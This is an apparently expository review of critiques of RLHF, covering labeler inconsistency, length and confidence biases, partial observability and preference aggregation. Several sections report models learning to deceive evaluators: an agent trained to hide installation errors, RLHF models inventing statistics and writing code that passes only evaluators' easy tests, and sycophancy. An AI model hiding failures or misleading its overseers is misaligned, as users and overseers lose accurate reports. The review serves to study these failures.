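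The InstructGPT paper would have done fairly well on the items about people. Ouyang and colleagues reported how they picked labelers, what form the rankings took, how often labelers agreed, and how well the reward model predicted the preferences of people whose rankings it hadn't been trained on. Because of these disclosures, Casper and colleagues could criticize OpenAI for choosing labelers who agreed with its researchers. But they misread one result, writing that roughly half of the people OpenAI worked with were Filipino or Bangladeshi. The survey behind that figure had 19 respondents, 44% of them from those two countries.

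The list omits pay, which is odd because an auditor would want to know about pay if it affects the quality of the feedback. Casper and colleagues argue elsewhere in the paper that companies often pay by the example, which gives labelers a reason to rush. They also report that OpenAI paid workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour for distressing work.

A fair test of whether companies adopted the proposals in 2025 and 2026 would check each company's model documentation against the 2023 list, item by item. The nearest published figure is the Tülu 3 team's count of leading models whose post-training data had been released, which was zero by late 2024. That count is weak evidence about disclosure in the sense Casper and colleagues meant, because a company could satisfy every item on their list without releasing a single comparison, or publish a large dataset without saying who the labelers were.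 It also doesn't cover 2025 or 2026.

### OpenAI and Christiano

OpenAI had acknowledged two of the fundamental problems almost a year before the critique. In OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu called RLHF their main technique for aligning the company's deployed language models, but they didn't expect it to be enough for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people across most kinds of work. They wrote that RLHF "has a fundamental limitation" because it assumes that people can accurately judge what the system does. People could do so for most of the requests OpenAI received in 2022, but they would struggle to find every flaw in a large codebase or a scientific paper, and a model might learn to tell them what they want to hear.

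They planned to help the judges, mainly through recursive reward modeling, in which people use AI systems trained on easier tasks to evaluate harder ones. For example, a person who hasn't read a book can check a summary of it against model-written summaries of its chapters. OpenAI had also trained a model to criticize its own answers, and people who read the criticisms found 50% more flaws. If they had been finding four flaws in ten without help, they would find six with it, which is a large improvement, but they would still miss four.

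Leike, Schulman and Wu wanted AI systems to eventually do most alignment research, with people reviewing the results. The plan depends on their belief that judging such research is much easier than producing it. If a reviewer can't distinguish a sound proposal from one with a subtle error, the limitation they described returns where a mistake would do the most harm. They acknowledge that AI help could amplify small biases in the assistant, and that the least capable system able to help might already be dangerous. Casper and colleagues similarly object that somebody first has to align the assistant. They cite experiments in which people disagreed with AI-generated feedback in up to 10%, 22% or 46% of cases, depending on the task.

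The critics and OpenAI therefore agreed on what was wrong with the method. Casper and colleagues themselves wrote that research and product teams already knew about many of its shortcomings. They objected that little public work had set the problems out systematically, and that companies were relying on the method anyway.

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper that scaled up learning from preferences, had defended RLHF research in January 2023, after leaving OpenAI. He was responding to people worried about AI safety who thought the research had done more harm than good. Casper and colleagues quote his description of RLHF as a "basic solution" to get working before attempting harder problems.

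Christiano argued that you learn more about how a method fails by building it than by predicting its failures, and that before 2017 most researchers he spoke to thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical. He also argued that, like RLHF, the more ambitious proposals of recursive reward modeling and debate (in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge) need a model that learns a reward from a slow and costly evaluator. He never claimed that simple RLHF would be enough. Since 2015 he had expected it to run into trouble, partly because consequences are hard to evaluate and partly because a system might behave well until it had the chance to do serious damage.

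Christiano spent most effort on the objection that RLHF, by making chatbots more useful, brings in money and speeds up the development of dangerous systems. He replied that the effect was small, because other kinds of training worked nearly as well and companies would have adopted RLHF sooner or later. A critic answered that RLHF was about the only thing separating ChatGPT from GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano thought that ChatGPT had succeeded because it was a conversational product anyone could use, and that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

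The InstructGPT results count somewhat against his argument, since labelers preferred the model trained with reinforcement learning to the supervised one by nearly three to one. But the labelers compared answers side by side, while the public saw only ChatGPT, and nobody can test how people would have received a supervised chatbot in November 2022. He also makes the narrower point that the underlying model had improved a good deal since GPT-3, and there the critic's comparison is clearly too simple.

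Christiano and the 32 authors were mostly answering different questions. He asked whether the research had been worth doing, while they asked whether companies could rely on the method in finished products. Research can be worth doing even if companies can't rely on the method, and Casper and colleagues come close to this view. The two sides differ more on timing. Christiano wrote that nearly all the arguments against training on human evaluations apply to systems beyond human level, and that nobody knows how far beyond. The experiment with the summaries suggests that people's judgment becomes unreliable sooner than that, at least without help. Whether help can keep their judgment reliable as systems improve is an empirical question, and the 50% gain from criticisms is an early result on one kind of task.

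### Is "helpful, honest and harmless" the right goal?

Other critics think the goal itself is badly chosen. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025), in *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, examine the three words that Anthropic researchers proposed in 2021 as criteria for an aligned AI. The seven authors work in computing, philosophy and engineering at Umeå in Sweden and at two Dutch universities. They posted a preprint, *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, in June 2024, and *Ethics and Information Technology* published the article a year later. They don't dispute that feedback improved language models, but they argue that it is "deeply insufficient" for making AI safe or ethical, and that treating it as a complete answer could set both aims back.

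They first object that the words are vague. The Anthropic researchers who proposed these criteria wrote that they were partly subjective, and that whoever deploys an AI must take responsibility for how they define alignment. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported that for the most part they "simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues see a contradiction in the company leaving a moral decision to people hired to choose between answers, then reporting that the model has become more harmless without having said what harmless means.

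Detailed instructions don't avoid the problem. OpenAI's researchers wrote guidelines for InstructGPT's labelers, and they suspected that one guideline had taught the model to hedge. Guidelines put the researchers' values into the model where the labelers' would otherwise go. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues would probably accept this, since they argue that somebody makes a moral and political choice in either case and ought to answer for it.

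The 32 authors also point out that Anthropic's Constitutional AI method selects the less harmful of two responses, which is still harmful if both are. The Bradley–Terry model supports this point because it uses only the difference between scores, so a pair of answers scored −5 and −6 gives exactly the same prediction as a pair scored 6 and 5. The comparisons therefore don't show what score makes an answer acceptable. This matters less if labelers also compare harmful answers with safe ones, such as a polite refusal, because the policy then learns that the refusal scores higher. It matters most for requests where every answer the labelers saw was bad.

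The prompt in Constitutional AI also asks for the response that a "wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would more likely give. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues object that these virtues can conflict and that none of them is the same as avoiding harm. For example, a friendly answer might reassure someone describing chest pain when a blunt one would tell them to go to a hospital.

Many harms also can't be seen in a single answer, because they depend on who uses it and for what. A persuasive letter that appears to come from a bank is harmless as a writing exercise, but a fraudster could send it to 10,000 pensioners. A labeler comparing two drafts can't tell how the letter will be used. Ouyang and colleagues had dropped their question about potential harm for the same reason.

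Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues use Nancy Leveson's idea of the "curse of flexibility" to explain why general-purpose chatbots are especially hard to make safe. Leveson studies accidents in systems such as aircraft and power plants. Physical limits restrict what can go wrong with a machine, but software can do almost anything, so engineers keep adding functions until nobody can state what the system should do, or even what it should not do. Without such a statement there is nothing to test against. Training a model on labelers' preferences produces a score, which is a poor substitute for a list of requirements. Engineers in Leveson's field would also look at the people who use the system, those it affects, and the institutions around it.

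Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues summarize the 2023 critique and distinguish it from their own by saying that its challenges concern only the technical side of training. That is a little unfair, because Casper and colleagues also called for more work on social choice, raised the question of who controls AI systems, and argued that the benefits and costs of RLHF should be shared fairly. But the two groups would disagree about what counts as success. If a company could measure what its labelers want without error and train a model to give exactly that, most of the 23 problems would be gone. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues would still ask why the labelers' wishes should decide how the model treats everyone else, and who is responsible for the harm when it is used in settings the labelers never imagined.

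## Do comparisons show what people want?

RLHF treats a labeler's choice between two answers as evidence that the labeler wants answers like the chosen one and could tell which was better. This is the first of InstructGPT's four working assumptions. The theorists who proved bounds on learned rewards mostly assumed it, and the workshops on models of human feedback were held largely to question it. Researchers have tested it with simulated robots, crowdworkers, teachers and programmers.

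### Judging the reward or the decision

The Bradley–Terry model gives every option a score. When the option is a stretch of behavior, such as one of the video clips Christiano and colleagues used to teach a simulated robot to backflip, researchers usually define its score as the total reward the agent collects during the clip. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue that people rarely judge clips this way and instead judge how good the agent's decisions were.

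Suppose a robot loses a point for every step until it reaches its charging station, and it starts five steps away. In one clip it takes two steps toward the station, and in another it takes two steps away. It loses two points in both, so the usual model predicts that labelers will split evenly. Nearly everyone would prefer the first clip. Knox and colleagues replace the reward with regret, the amount that the decisions in the clip cost compared with the best possible behavior:

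$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big(\text{reward in the clip} + V^*(\text{end})\big)$$

Here $V^*$ is the total reward that the best behavior would earn from a given position. It is −5 at the start, −3 after two steps toward the station and −7 after two steps away. The first clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the second has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. If a clip's score is minus its regret, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the first clip a 98% chance of being preferred. In a 2022 paper, Knox and several of the same colleagues had found that regret also explained real people's comparisons better than reward did.

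The 2023 paper examines what happens when people judge decisions but the training method assumes they judged reward. The method then learns how much worse each action is than the best one available, a quantity called the advantage. The best action scores zero and every other action scores less. Knox and colleagues prove that a policy trained with the exact advantage as its reward chooses the same actions as one trained on the true reward. Training on the advantage is also faster, because each action's score already includes the later consequences.

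The trouble comes from estimation error. Comparisons between clips of equal length can't reveal a constant added to every score. Suppose every score comes out 1.1 too high. A step toward the charging station then earns 1.1 instead of zero, and a step away earns −0.9 instead of −2. The robot gains 0.2 each time it steps away and back, so it can earn more by pacing forever than by charging. If every score comes out too low, even the best action scores below zero, and the robot will end a task it should continue. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 tests in small grid worlds with simulated preferences. In 75 of them, treating the learned scores as a reward gave a different result from taking the highest-scoring action, and this bias predicted which method would do better in 73 of the 75. They call the mistake "surprisingly less harmful" than expected, but warn against relying on it.

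The two readings agree when a chatbot answers a single prompt, because both answers respond to that prompt and end the task, but they differ in a conversation. Companies have trained chatbots as if each reply were a separate task. This is hard to justify if a labeler's choice reflects only the reward from that reply, but it makes sense if labelers judge the reply as a step in the conversation. For example, a labeler may prefer a clarifying question, which doesn't help the user immediately, because it should lead to a better answer.

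Judging a decision requires a belief about what will happen next. Whether a person prefers that a robot take a short route across ice or a longer way around depends on whether they expect it to slip. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* reports a human study in which people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences, and simple interventions changed those beliefs. In simulations, training often went worse when labelers assumed the agent would act perfectly, which is the assumption built into regret.

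Better instructions are the natural response to these problems, since companies already write instructions for labelers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* describes three human studies of whether researchers can get people to answer the way the preference model assumes, without changing what they want. The approach is sensible if labelers have a view and only need to know how to express it, but it also means that the data partly reflect the instructions.

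### Answers without opinions

Instructions don't help a labeler who has no view. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that when surveys put the same political questions to the same people months apart, many gave answers that looked nearly random. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People without a view answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Psychologists later found that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, they choose differently when a doctor says a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when the doctor says it has a 10% mortality rate.

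Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this research to RLHF in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They argue that researchers should check whether labelers' answers are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. In two public datasets with scores of up to 100, they looked for pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent. They found inconsistent ratings in 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM, where people rated chatbots' replies, and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a prompt was.

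They also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs. This fits the overall 20% only if the more consistent raters supplied most of the pairs, or if the median leaves out raters who never contradicted themselves.

In 44 of the PRISM cases, the person had rated exactly the same reply to the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases by what they thought had gone wrong:

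| Type of response | Cases | Example | Suggested treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude | 25 | A routine reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 from one person | Drop it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
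| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement got 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

The 25 non-attitudes make up 57% of the contradictions but a much smaller share of all the ratings. The sorting also depends on whether the researchers thought anyone could have an opinion about the content, so a careless click on a greeting would count as a non-attitude.

In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues compared pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. Raters scored the two versions within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 in one wording and 0 in the other. The comparison used only three pairs of prompts, though 100 people took part.

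Labelers with no real preference affect a reward model differently depending on whether they choose at random. Suppose 60 of 100 labelers have a real preference and 80% of those prefer answer A to answer B. If the other 40 choose at random, A wins 48 + 20 = 68 comparisons. The reward model then scores A higher than B by $\log(68/32)$, or 0.75, instead of the 1.39 it would learn from the 60 alone. The order is right, but the gap is too small, which matters when training weighs the score against the KL penalty. If the other 40 all choose B because it is longer, A wins only 48 comparisons and the reward model scores B higher.

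Ghafouri and colleagues have some evidence that the errors aren't random. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher than the other half. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The scale could explain part of this, since a person who gives every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent. The labels therefore depend on which raters you keep, but those raters aren't necessarily right. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

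Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly people hold their choices by secretly swapping them. People comparing unfamiliar texts failed to notice 91% of the swaps. This suggests they weren't very attached to their choices. It is weaker evidence about whether the choices were sound, because somebody can pick the better of two summaries for good reasons and forget a minute later which one it was.

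The best reply is that many of the comparisons used in RLHF are easier than these tasks. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that labelers' judgments are probably quite stable when the difference in quality is clear, and they expect instability mostly on questions about values. Both of their datasets also use numerical ratings, and people may change their ratings on a 100-point scale without changing their minds about which answer is better. InstructGPT's reward model correctly predicted about 70% of the choices made by labelers whose data it wasn't trained on, compared with the 50% expected if those choices had been random.

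A company that collects 30,000 comparisons could check labelers' consistency by asking them to repeat 5% of the comparisons, which would cost about $450 at the price AlpacaFarm's team paid. This would reveal people who contradict themselves, but not that one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, since each can be consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviews and statistical comparisons between groups to find such differences.

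### Confident answers and long answers

A reward model can also predict new labelers' choices because labelers share a weakness. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, looked for such weaknesses in crowdworkers' judgments. One group rated the overall quality of 900 texts, mostly from language models, and another marked ten types of error in them, such as factual mistakes, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. Refusals lowered the quality ratings most, much more than factual errors or contradictions of the source material did.

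To test whether tone affects judgment, the researchers told models to answer either cautiously or assertively, and hid these instructions from the crowdworkers. They then compared the crowdworkers' error counts with their own careful checks of 300 examples for each type of error. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive text. They reported more factual errors in cautious text than in ordinary answers, although the researchers found fewer. Overall quality ratings rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68).

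The researchers also found that Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models of the same rated quality. They call this finding preliminary, and the models did differ in many other ways. Blunsom and Bartolo also worked at Cohere, which made the model that came out as the most modest.

A written list of criteria that includes factual accuracy makes labelers consider it, but doesn't ensure that they judge it correctly. The crowdworkers who missed errors in assertive text were working from such a list. The study also included answers to the wrong prompt as an attention check. Crowdworkers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but also marked them as less factual, which they weren't. Their general impression of an answer had influenced their judgment of a separate criterion. Hosking and colleagues think that precise instructions, examples and trained, well-paid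 annotators could reduce the effect.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets, covering web questions, technical questions and general conversation. The answers got longer in all three, from 100 tokens to 230 on average for the web questions. When the team compared answers of similar length from before and after PPO, only part of the gain in reward remained: 2% for web questions, 27% for conversation and 53% for technical questions.

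Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. Simulated labelers preferred the resulting model's answers to the supervised model's 56% of the time on web questions, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. On conversation, the figures were 64% and 63%. Length alone didn't explain these preferences, because picking the longest of eight answers from the supervised model gave win rates of 48% and 52%, respectively. Singhal and colleagues think the KL penalty stopped the model from padding its answers, so it had to become more descriptive to reach the target.

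It is less clear how much of this is the labelers' fault. Longer answers can be more informative, and people may want them. The three datasets favored longer answers only slightly, but the reward models trained on them favored longer answers strongly. Human labelers compared answers only for the web questions. The technical preferences came from votes on a website, and the conversation preferences came from an automatic procedure. One change to the reward model's training reduced the correlation between score and length on all three datasets without making the model less accurate, so better training can fix part of the problem. None of the remedies the team tried during PPO worked on all three.

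### What labelers don't see

Both of these studies showed labelers the whole answer. When an AI agent installs software or searches the web, labelers don't see most of its work and may see only a log or a final message. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns in that case. They assume that labelers form a belief about what happened from what they can see, then choose by the Bradley–Terry rule based on how good they believe each result is.

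One of their examples is an agent that can install software, skip the installation, or install it with a setting that hides error messages. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the installation works 40% of the time. A success is worth 3, skipping is worth 0, and a visible failure is worth −3. A hidden failure is worth −4, which is worse because the user doesn't find out. If the log shows nothing about the installation, the labeler thinks there is a 25% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 75% chance that it skipped the step, so the labeler's expected value is −1.

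| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the labeler |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −1 |
| Installs and shows errors | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Installs and hides errors | −1.2 | 0.6 |

RLHF would train the agent to hide errors, the worst of the three. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. More suspicious labelers don't solve the problem. If they are 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure, they value silence at −3.6, and installing with visible errors looks best to them, although skipping is still better. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, in which the agent gives up real value to make a good impression. They prove that if RLHF settles on the wrong policy because labelers see only part of what happens, that policy shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The result also covers DPO, since it learns from the same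 choices.

One remedy is a training method that accounts for the labelers' limited view. It produced the right policy in three of four small simulated cases where ordinary RLHF went wrong. Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck, because the labelers' choices didn't contain enough information to identify the right policy. The method also requires knowing what labelers believe when they see an incomplete log, which is hard to find out and varies from person to person.

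A more practical reply is to show labelers plausible outcomes of following an AI's advice before asking for their feedback. *RLHS* (2026) does this with simulations. In tests on shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice, the method outperformed ordinary RLHF in human evaluations, with both PPO and DPO. It suits advice whose results appear soon and are easy to describe. A simulation can also be wrong. For example, a model with false information about a restaurant might predict a good meal there.

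### Evaluators before and after RLHF

The experiments on confidence and length show that labelers make mistakes, but not whether training makes those mistakes worse. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this by comparing how well people judged the same model's answers before and after RLHF.

The researchers used two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, picked one of two answers to a question and argued for it. In the other, it wrote a program. For the reading task, the researchers recruited 35 native English speakers through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students. For the programming task, they recruited 10 students with Python experience. Evaluators had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgments. They could write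 and run their own tests on the programs.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one policy on a reward model built from people's judgments of similar arguments, and another on a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. They didn't have enough human data for programming, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

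| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong judgments, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After training, people approved of the models' answers more often, although the answers became barely more correct, if at all. In the first row, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two options, which is worse than chance. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators got worse, depending on the setup, so a few gullible recruits can't explain the result. The evaluators tried as hard as before, using the full three minutes for the reading questions and spending slightly longer on the trained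 model's programs than on the original model's.

The original model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent, sometimes starting with one option and ending with the other. After RLHF, its arguments for wrong answers were consistent and included more convincing made-up evidence, such as statistics that weren't in the passage. Its incorrect programs were harder to read and passed the tests that evaluators tended to write. In one case, a program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's own tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the benchmark's tests but usually failed the evaluator's first test.

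When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models got better at the tasks and misled people far less often. So the problem came from rewarding answers that looked right to somebody in a hurry, even when they were wrong, and not from reinforcement learning itself. RLVR has much the same problem when a program checks answers with a few easy tests, because wrong answers can pass them.

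Expert labelers are a partial answer. These evaluators were already experienced, and the bonuses gave them a reason to be careful, which is close to what Hosking and colleagues had recommended. Time probably matters more. The right answers for the reading task came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so people could answer the questions when they had long enough to read. A company could pay labelers to take that long, but it could then afford far fewer comparisons. The bound by Zhu and colleagues and the scaling experiments by Gao and colleagues suggest that fewer comparisons also make a reward model worse, so experiments are needed to find the best balance between time per comparison and number of comparisons.

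AI assistance could save some of that time. Models could criticize an answer, write tests, break a task into smaller parts or debate each other in front of a judge. OpenAI's 2022 experiment with written criticisms included subtle and misleading errors, but Wen and colleagues note that most later work on assistance doesn't, although those are the errors people need help with. They also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at catching a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on theirs. Replacing people with AI judges has its own difficulty, because the fifteen language models that Wu tested in the swapped-choice experiment noticed swaps mainly by matching text, not by checking the choice against their own judgment.

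Wen and colleagues used models with 7 billion parameters, which are now far behind the best. A 2026 model would get most of these reading questions right, so people would approve fewer wrong answers overall, even if they were no better at catching the ones that remained. A fair repeat would need questions that a current model still gets wrong. The 2026 results from Ghafouri and colleagues and from Wu should become outdated more slowly, because they concern people's own consistency, which better models don't improve.

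### Preferences or standards?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that labelers' preferences would be the wrong target even if labelers had firm views, saw everything and never made a mistake. The paper criticizes a group of ideas it calls preferentism: people act roughly to satisfy their preferences, a rational agent maximizes expected utility (a numerical measure of how well outcomes satisfy its preferences), and an aligned AI satisfies the preferences of one person or the combined preferences of many. It says most alignment work, including RLHF and DPO, accepts at least two of these ideas.

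The first objection is that a choice doesn't identify a preference without a theory of how people make mistakes. If somebody chooses A over B 73% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model scores A one point higher. But the same choices would fit a person who prefers B and usually picks A by mistake. That explanation is implausible, but the data can't exclude it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result that even a preference for simpler explanations doesn't rule it out. Researchers therefore need assumptions about human error from outside the data, and psychology suggests that the errors are systematic and not just noise.

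Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that one number can't represent values that people don't trade against each other. Suppose a patient can't say whether a blunt medical answer or a gentle one is better. A reward model gives them equal scores. If they were equal, a small improvement to the blunt answer, such as adding the clinic's phone number, should make it the better one. But the patient may still be unable to choose. The researchers suggest representations that allow for this, including several separate scores for each option or rankings that leave some pairs unordered.

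In their view, people also construct preferences from reasons and values, which can conflict or change. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* covers two older versions of this doubt. The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1973 that a choice is not the same as a preference, and Albert Hirschman argued in 1984 that people have preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone might pick the flattering answer every time and wish they didn't.

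Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow the standards that suit its role, as a doctor or a teacher does. A general chatbot would follow the standard of a good assistant, and the people it affects would negotiate what that means. This explains more clearly what was wrong with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. If users liked being agreed with, the system satisfied their preferences, but it still fell short of this standard because a good assistant doesn't agree with everything users say.

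A defender of preferences can reply that standards take power away from users. A company that sets them can overrule what people ask for and call it good conduct, whereas comparisons give ordinary people at least some influence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want all the relevant people to agree on the standards, but negotiating them is much harder than collecting comparisons. They describe their paper as a broad review with a research agenda and say they don't offer a decisive argument for any one of their claims.

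The two sides differ less in practice than in philosophy. OpenAI's labelers followed written guidelines, so they were already judging, in part, whether an answer met a standard. Constitutional AI used a model to apply written principles, and the rubrics in DR Tulu work in a similar way. Under any of these methods, labelers can judge which of two answers comes closer to the standard without having a personal preference, but they still have to notice a made-up statistic in three minutes.

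## Can one reward model stand for many people?

Even labelers who have firm views, see everything that matters and make no mistakes can prefer different answers, but InstructGPT's reward model gave each answer a single score. The second working assumption, that one reward model can stand for many people, is fairly safe if people mostly agree. OpenAI's training labelers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, but the company had picked them partly for agreeing with its researchers, so this figure is weak evidence of how often other people would agree.

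### How much people disagree

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared answers from nine OpenAI and AI21 Labs language models with those of the American public. It used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys on subjects from guns to personal relationships. The researchers calculated how 60 demographic groups had answered, and used the probability each model gave to each option as its answer.

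The agreement score measures how far answers would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose a question has four options, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and the public splits evenly between the top two. A model that always picks "a great deal" is half a step away on average, out of a possible three, so it scores 1 − 0.5/3, or 0.83. A model that always picks "not at all" is 2.5 steps away and scores 0.17.

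Each of the 60 groups was closer to the public as a whole than any model was. On most topics, the models were about as far from the public as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change. Training on human feedback didn't help. The scores below are for davinci, an OpenAI model without such training, and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with PPO.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
| --- | --- | --- |
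| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The trained model, text-davinci-003, gave answers closer to those of liberals and richer people than to those of conservatives and poorer people. It was further from all four groups than davinci was, because text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which no group of Americans does. Santurkar and colleagues found that it matched the most common answers of liberals and moderates but not the variety of views within those groups.

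Even a narrow majority among labelers can cause what looks like mode collapse, the loss of variety that Casper and colleagues describe. If 55% of labelers prefer one answer to another, the Bradley–Terry model scores it 0.20 higher. With InstructGPT's KL penalty coefficient, $\beta = 0.02$, the policy that maximizes the training objective writes the favorite more than 20,000 times as often as the other answer, if the starting model wrote both equally often. A $\beta$ of 1 would reproduce the 55–45 split, but training could then change the model's other behavior much less.

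It is harder to say how much of the shift came from the labelers. The groups that OpenAI's models matched best resemble the young, educated people in the InstructGPT survey, but Santurkar and colleagues caution that the data behind OpenAI's products aren't public. AI21's feedback-trained model behaved much like the models trained without feedback. Every model, including those trained only on internet text, poorly matched the views of people over 65 and widowed people. The study also covers only Americans, multiple-choice questions and models that are now old. The team offered its scores as a way to spot problems and warned against optimizing them, since a chatbot doesn't need to reproduce every view the public holds.

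Those surveys record opinions on public issues, whereas Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected opinions of chatbots in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Late in 2023, they recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, including samples of the US and UK populations roughly matched to the census. Participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. They could talk about anything, something that reflected their values, or something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every reply on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". The researchers told the models to stay under 50 words so that the ratings wouldn't depend on length.

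Participants mostly agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, and rated the importance of each at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They were divided on whether a model should reflect their own values. The average rating for that was 54, with answers spread widely on both sides.

The ranking of the models depended on whom the researchers asked and what people talked about. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than it did overall, and Mistral 7B, a small French model, ranked seven places higher among Africans. Zephyr, a small open model trained with DPO, did well on controversial subjects and poorly when people could talk about anything, while Claude 2 did the reverse.

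Kirk and colleagues then let different groups choose a model for everybody. When 100 white Americans chose, the US sample as a whole did slightly better on average than when a representative group of 100 chose, but people who weren't white did worse. No choice of model satisfied most people. The most popular model in the US sample was a participant's favorite, out of up to four, only 45% of the time.

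Some of this disagreement is noise. Ghafouri and colleagues later found that PRISM's participants often contradicted themselves when rating similar replies, and Kirk and colleagues found that random groups of 100 people produced quite different rankings. The sample also leaned white, Western and educated. But noise alone wouldn't explain why people agree about facts and disagree about values.

### How a reward model counts votes

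Suppose labelers compare three answers to one prompt, and 55% rank A over B over C while 45% rank B over C over A. The table shows the share of labelers who prefer each row's answer to each column's.

| Answer | Over A | Over B | Over C | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| C | 0.45 | 0 | – | 0.45 |

Most labelers prefer A to B, and most prefer A to C. But if the dataset has equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model scores B 0.53 points above A and C 0.99 points below A. The reward model predicts that 63% of labelers prefer B to A, when only 45% do. More data wouldn't correct this, because no set of three scores fits the labelers' preferences.

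Training raises an answer's score when the answer wins more comparisons than the model predicts and lowers it when the answer wins fewer. It stops when the two totals match for every answer $i$:

$$\sum_{j \neq i} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sum_{j \neq i} P(i \succ j)$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for answer $i$ if it is compared once with every other answer, and the right side is the "Total" column. An answer with a higher score has a better predicted chance of winning each comparison, so it has more predicted wins. Since predicted and actual wins are equal, the answer with the most actual wins must have the highest score.

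Ranking by total wins is a voting rule called the Borda count, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. With three candidates, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third. Among 100 labelers, A gets 110 points, B gets 145 and C gets 45.

There is a reasonable case for the Borda count here, because nobody ranks B last, while 45% of labelers rank A last. If you had to give everyone the same answer, you might well pick B as a compromise.

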